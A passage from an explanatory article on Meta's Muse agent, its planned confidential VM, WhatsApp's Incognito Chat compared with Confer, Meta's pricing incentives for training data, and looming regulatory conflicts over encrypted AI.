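The clearest account of what he is working on comes from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha. *Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram* (UncoverAlpha, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Nat Friedman, one of its AI executives, personally recruited Marlinspike to build a private version of a different product, Muse. The newsletter presents Meta enthusiastically as an investment and gives no source for the recruitment, but its report fits Marlinspike's announcement that Confer's technology would support products "beyond the basic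 chat paradigm".

### Muse and its promised private version

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse is an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It can send email, book travel and pay for things, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Each user gets a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, called a Muse Secure VM, which holds the agent, the user's data and login details for other services.

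The VM is less private than its name suggests. Other users' agents can't get into Ana's VM, and Muse never receives her passwords. But her VM isn't a confidential VM, and only company policy keeps Meta's employees out. SiliconANGLE reports that David Singleton, a Meta vice president, told Wired the company could technically look inside. The policy is the same kind of promise as a training opt-out, but it protects much more, because the VM may hold access to Ana's email and bank card.

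Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises a stronger version, Muse Confidential VM, "later this year". Meta would encrypt the whole VM, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds. It appears not to have launched by early December. UncoverAlpha reports that Meta will give the design and source code to outside auditors, and that a continuous audit, open to public inspection, will follow the launch. These audits would be an improvement on policy alone, but unless Meta also published the source code, as Confer does, other researchers would have to take the auditors' word for what it contains.

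An agent is harder to protect than a chatbot. Ana's laptop can keep her Confer key and use it only when she opens her chats. But if Muse has to monitor her inbox overnight, her VM must be able to read her data the whole time, so the TEE has to hold a usable key for hours or days. That would give anyone who can attack the TEE much more time to do it.

Encrypting the VM would not be enough by itself. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that today's version of Muse sends limited data out of the VM for inference and telemetry, which is information about how the system is running. If Muse sent Ana's question to an ordinary GPU server, Meta could read it there. To keep its promise, Meta has to run the model in a TEE as well, which Private Processing already does for WhatsApp, and make sure the telemetry contains nothing from her conversations. The emails Muse sends and the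 purchases it makes will still reach other companies.

Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. In a VM escape, a program breaks out of its virtual machine and into the systems around it. A TEE isn't designed to stop that, since it protects what is inside a VM from the host. But it would help protect other users, because an intruder who escaped from one confidential VM and took over the host should still find everyone else's memory encrypted.

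### Confer and Incognito Chat compared

| What a user might check | Confer | Incognito Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines | Confer or a hosting company, which it hasn't documented | Meta |
| Source code | Public for the server image and proxy, apart from parts such as NVIDIA's drivers | Meta promised it for some components |
| Public log | Signed server releases | Server software and authorised machines |
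| Stored history | Ciphertext that only the user's devices can decrypt | None on Meta's servers |
| Choice of model | Paying users can choose between several | Meta's own |

Confer's main advantage over Meta's system is that outsiders can rebuild its server image. Meta's log can show that a user's phone is connecting to the same software as everyone else's. Without a rebuild, the log can't show what that software does, so the user depends more on the auditors.

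Meta is ahead on several other points. It has paid two security firms to examine Private Processing and let both publish their findings, and it logs its authorised machines. Incognito Chat is free, and because it stores nothing, users don't have to manage keys. Altering WhatsApp's installed app for a single user is also harder than altering Confer's web page for one.

Marlinspike is in the slightly odd position of helping Meta, which gives away something close to what he sells for $34.99 a month. People still have a reason to pay for Confer if they want to keep their chats, choose their model or avoid Meta, but probably not if they only want to ask one sensitive medical question.

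### Can people trust Meta with this?

Meta makes most of its money from advertising, which works better the more Meta knows about people. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* contrasts that business with Meta's promise to keep what users tell Muse out of its advertising systems. In most countries, Meta uses ordinary Meta AI chats to personalise advertisements.

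Its prices for developers give some idea of what conversations are worth to it for training. UncoverAlpha reports that Muse Spark 1.3 costs $1.25 per million tokens of input and $4.25 per million tokens of output. Developers who let Meta train on their data pay only $0.10 and $0.20. If nine tokens in ten are input, as the newsletter assumes for an agent, a million tokens cost

0.9 × $1.25 + 0.1 × $4.25 = $1.55 without training

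0.9 × $0.10 + 0.1 × $0.20 = $0.11 with training

Developers therefore pay about 14 times as much to keep their data private. Some of the discount for sharing it may be meant to attract customers, but a company that offers it clearly wants the data. According to *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026), training is on in Muse unless the user turns it off.

The best evidence on the other side is WhatsApp, whose messages Meta has kept encrypted by default since 2016, even though their contents would have been valuable to advertisers. Meta also plans to make money from Muse in ways other than advertising. Zuckerberg expects to take a small fee from transactions, and heavy users can subscribe for $20 or $100 a month. If people won't give an agent their email and bank details unless they trust it, Meta needs privacy to sell the product. This argument applies less to Incognito Chat, which has no obvious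 income of its own.

Instagram is a less encouraging precedent. Gioino (2026), in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*, reported in March that Meta would end support for end-to-end encrypted messages there on 8 May. Meta explained that few people had turned on the encryption and suggested that anyone who wanted it use WhatsApp. Meta announced Incognito Chat five days after the 8 May cutoff.

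Encryption was the default on WhatsApp but an option on Instagram, so Meta could withdraw it from Instagram without upsetting most users and cite their lack of interest as the reason. Incognito Chat is also an option, which people must choose each time. The "fully private mode for personal agents" that Zuckerberg wrote in August that people should have would be an option too. As long as ordinary Meta AI chats remain the default, Incognito Chat resembles Instagram's encryption more than WhatsApp's, and Marlinspike hasn't yet done "the same thing again".

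Supporters can reply that TEEs exist so that people don't have to trust the operator's motives. If Ana's phone checks the server properly, it doesn't matter whether Meta wants to read her chat. This is a good argument about past chats, since Meta could close Incognito Chat tomorrow and still be unable to read what she asked it in June. It is weaker about the future, because attestation can't make Meta keep offering the service. Ana also still has to trust Meta not to abuse its control of the WhatsApp app, which performs the check, or its physical access to the servers.

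A more ordinary risk is that Ana uses the wrong chat. In WhatsApp, she can message a friend, Meta AI or Muse, or start an Incognito Chat. Meta can't read her messages to the friend. It can read ordinary Meta AI chats, says it can't read Incognito Chats, and could look at what she tells Muse but has a policy against it. Fried warns that customers have to pay close attention if they want to limit what Meta receives. Marlinspike argued in "Confessions to a data lake" that an honest interface should match what happens beneath it. WhatsApp falls far short of that, because the four kinds of chat look much alike but have different protections.

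Better encryption also wouldn't resolve every complaint about Meta. The company is preparing a private processing mode that wearers of its AI glasses can choose, but Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Fried that this does nothing for the people whom the glasses' cameras and microphones record.

### Muffett's forecast of a clash with regulators

Alec Muffett, a security engineer who used to work on encryption at Facebook, predicted "a safety regulatory meltdown" in response to the March announcement. He had good reason to expect trouble, because governments and child protection charities had spent years opposing Meta's plans to encrypt its messaging apps, and a chatbot adds the worry that it may say something dangerous to a child. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI system when its maker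 can't see what people asked it.

The meltdown hasn't happened so far. Meta was already under legal and regulatory pressure over its data practices when it announced Incognito Chat, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026), but no regulator appears to have tried to stop the feature. The American states that sued in October targeted OpenAI, which can read its users' chats. The main public criticism of AI in encrypted messaging that autumn came from Portnoy and Klosowski, who thought it offered too little privacy rather than too much.

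Muffett didn't say when the conflict he described would come, but lawmakers are moving towards it. If Canada's Bill C-34 passes in its present form and covers Meta AI, its duties will apply to Ana's Incognito Chats but not to the WhatsApp messages she sends a friend in the same app. Meta could meet some of those duties with software inside the TEE, as Confer could. But if a user described planning an attack, Meta would know only that the person had opened an Incognito Chat. The Californian bill that requires a human moderator to review some conversations would be as difficult for Meta to comply with as for Confer.

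MySmartPrice's *Meta Launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp for Private AI Conversations* describes a planned feature, Side Chat, that would be even harder to classify. It will let a WhatsApp user consult Meta AI privately about a conversation with someone else. A regulator would have to decide whether the other person's messages remain private messages once the model has processed them, or become part of a chatbot conversation.

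A confidential version of Muse seems more likely to cause the clash than either chat feature, because an agent can act on a harmful request as well as answer it. A fraudster could have it email hundreds of people overnight. Today, separate models check requests to Muse and its replies for dangerous uses, and a program called Sentinel must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Sheasha explains that the models and Sentinel run on the user's own VM, in a part the agent can't reach. Meta could presumably keep them there when it encrypts the VM, so they could still block the fraudster's emails. But if they also reported the fraudster to Meta's staff, with the text of the emails as evidence, Meta would be reading data it had promised only the user could read.
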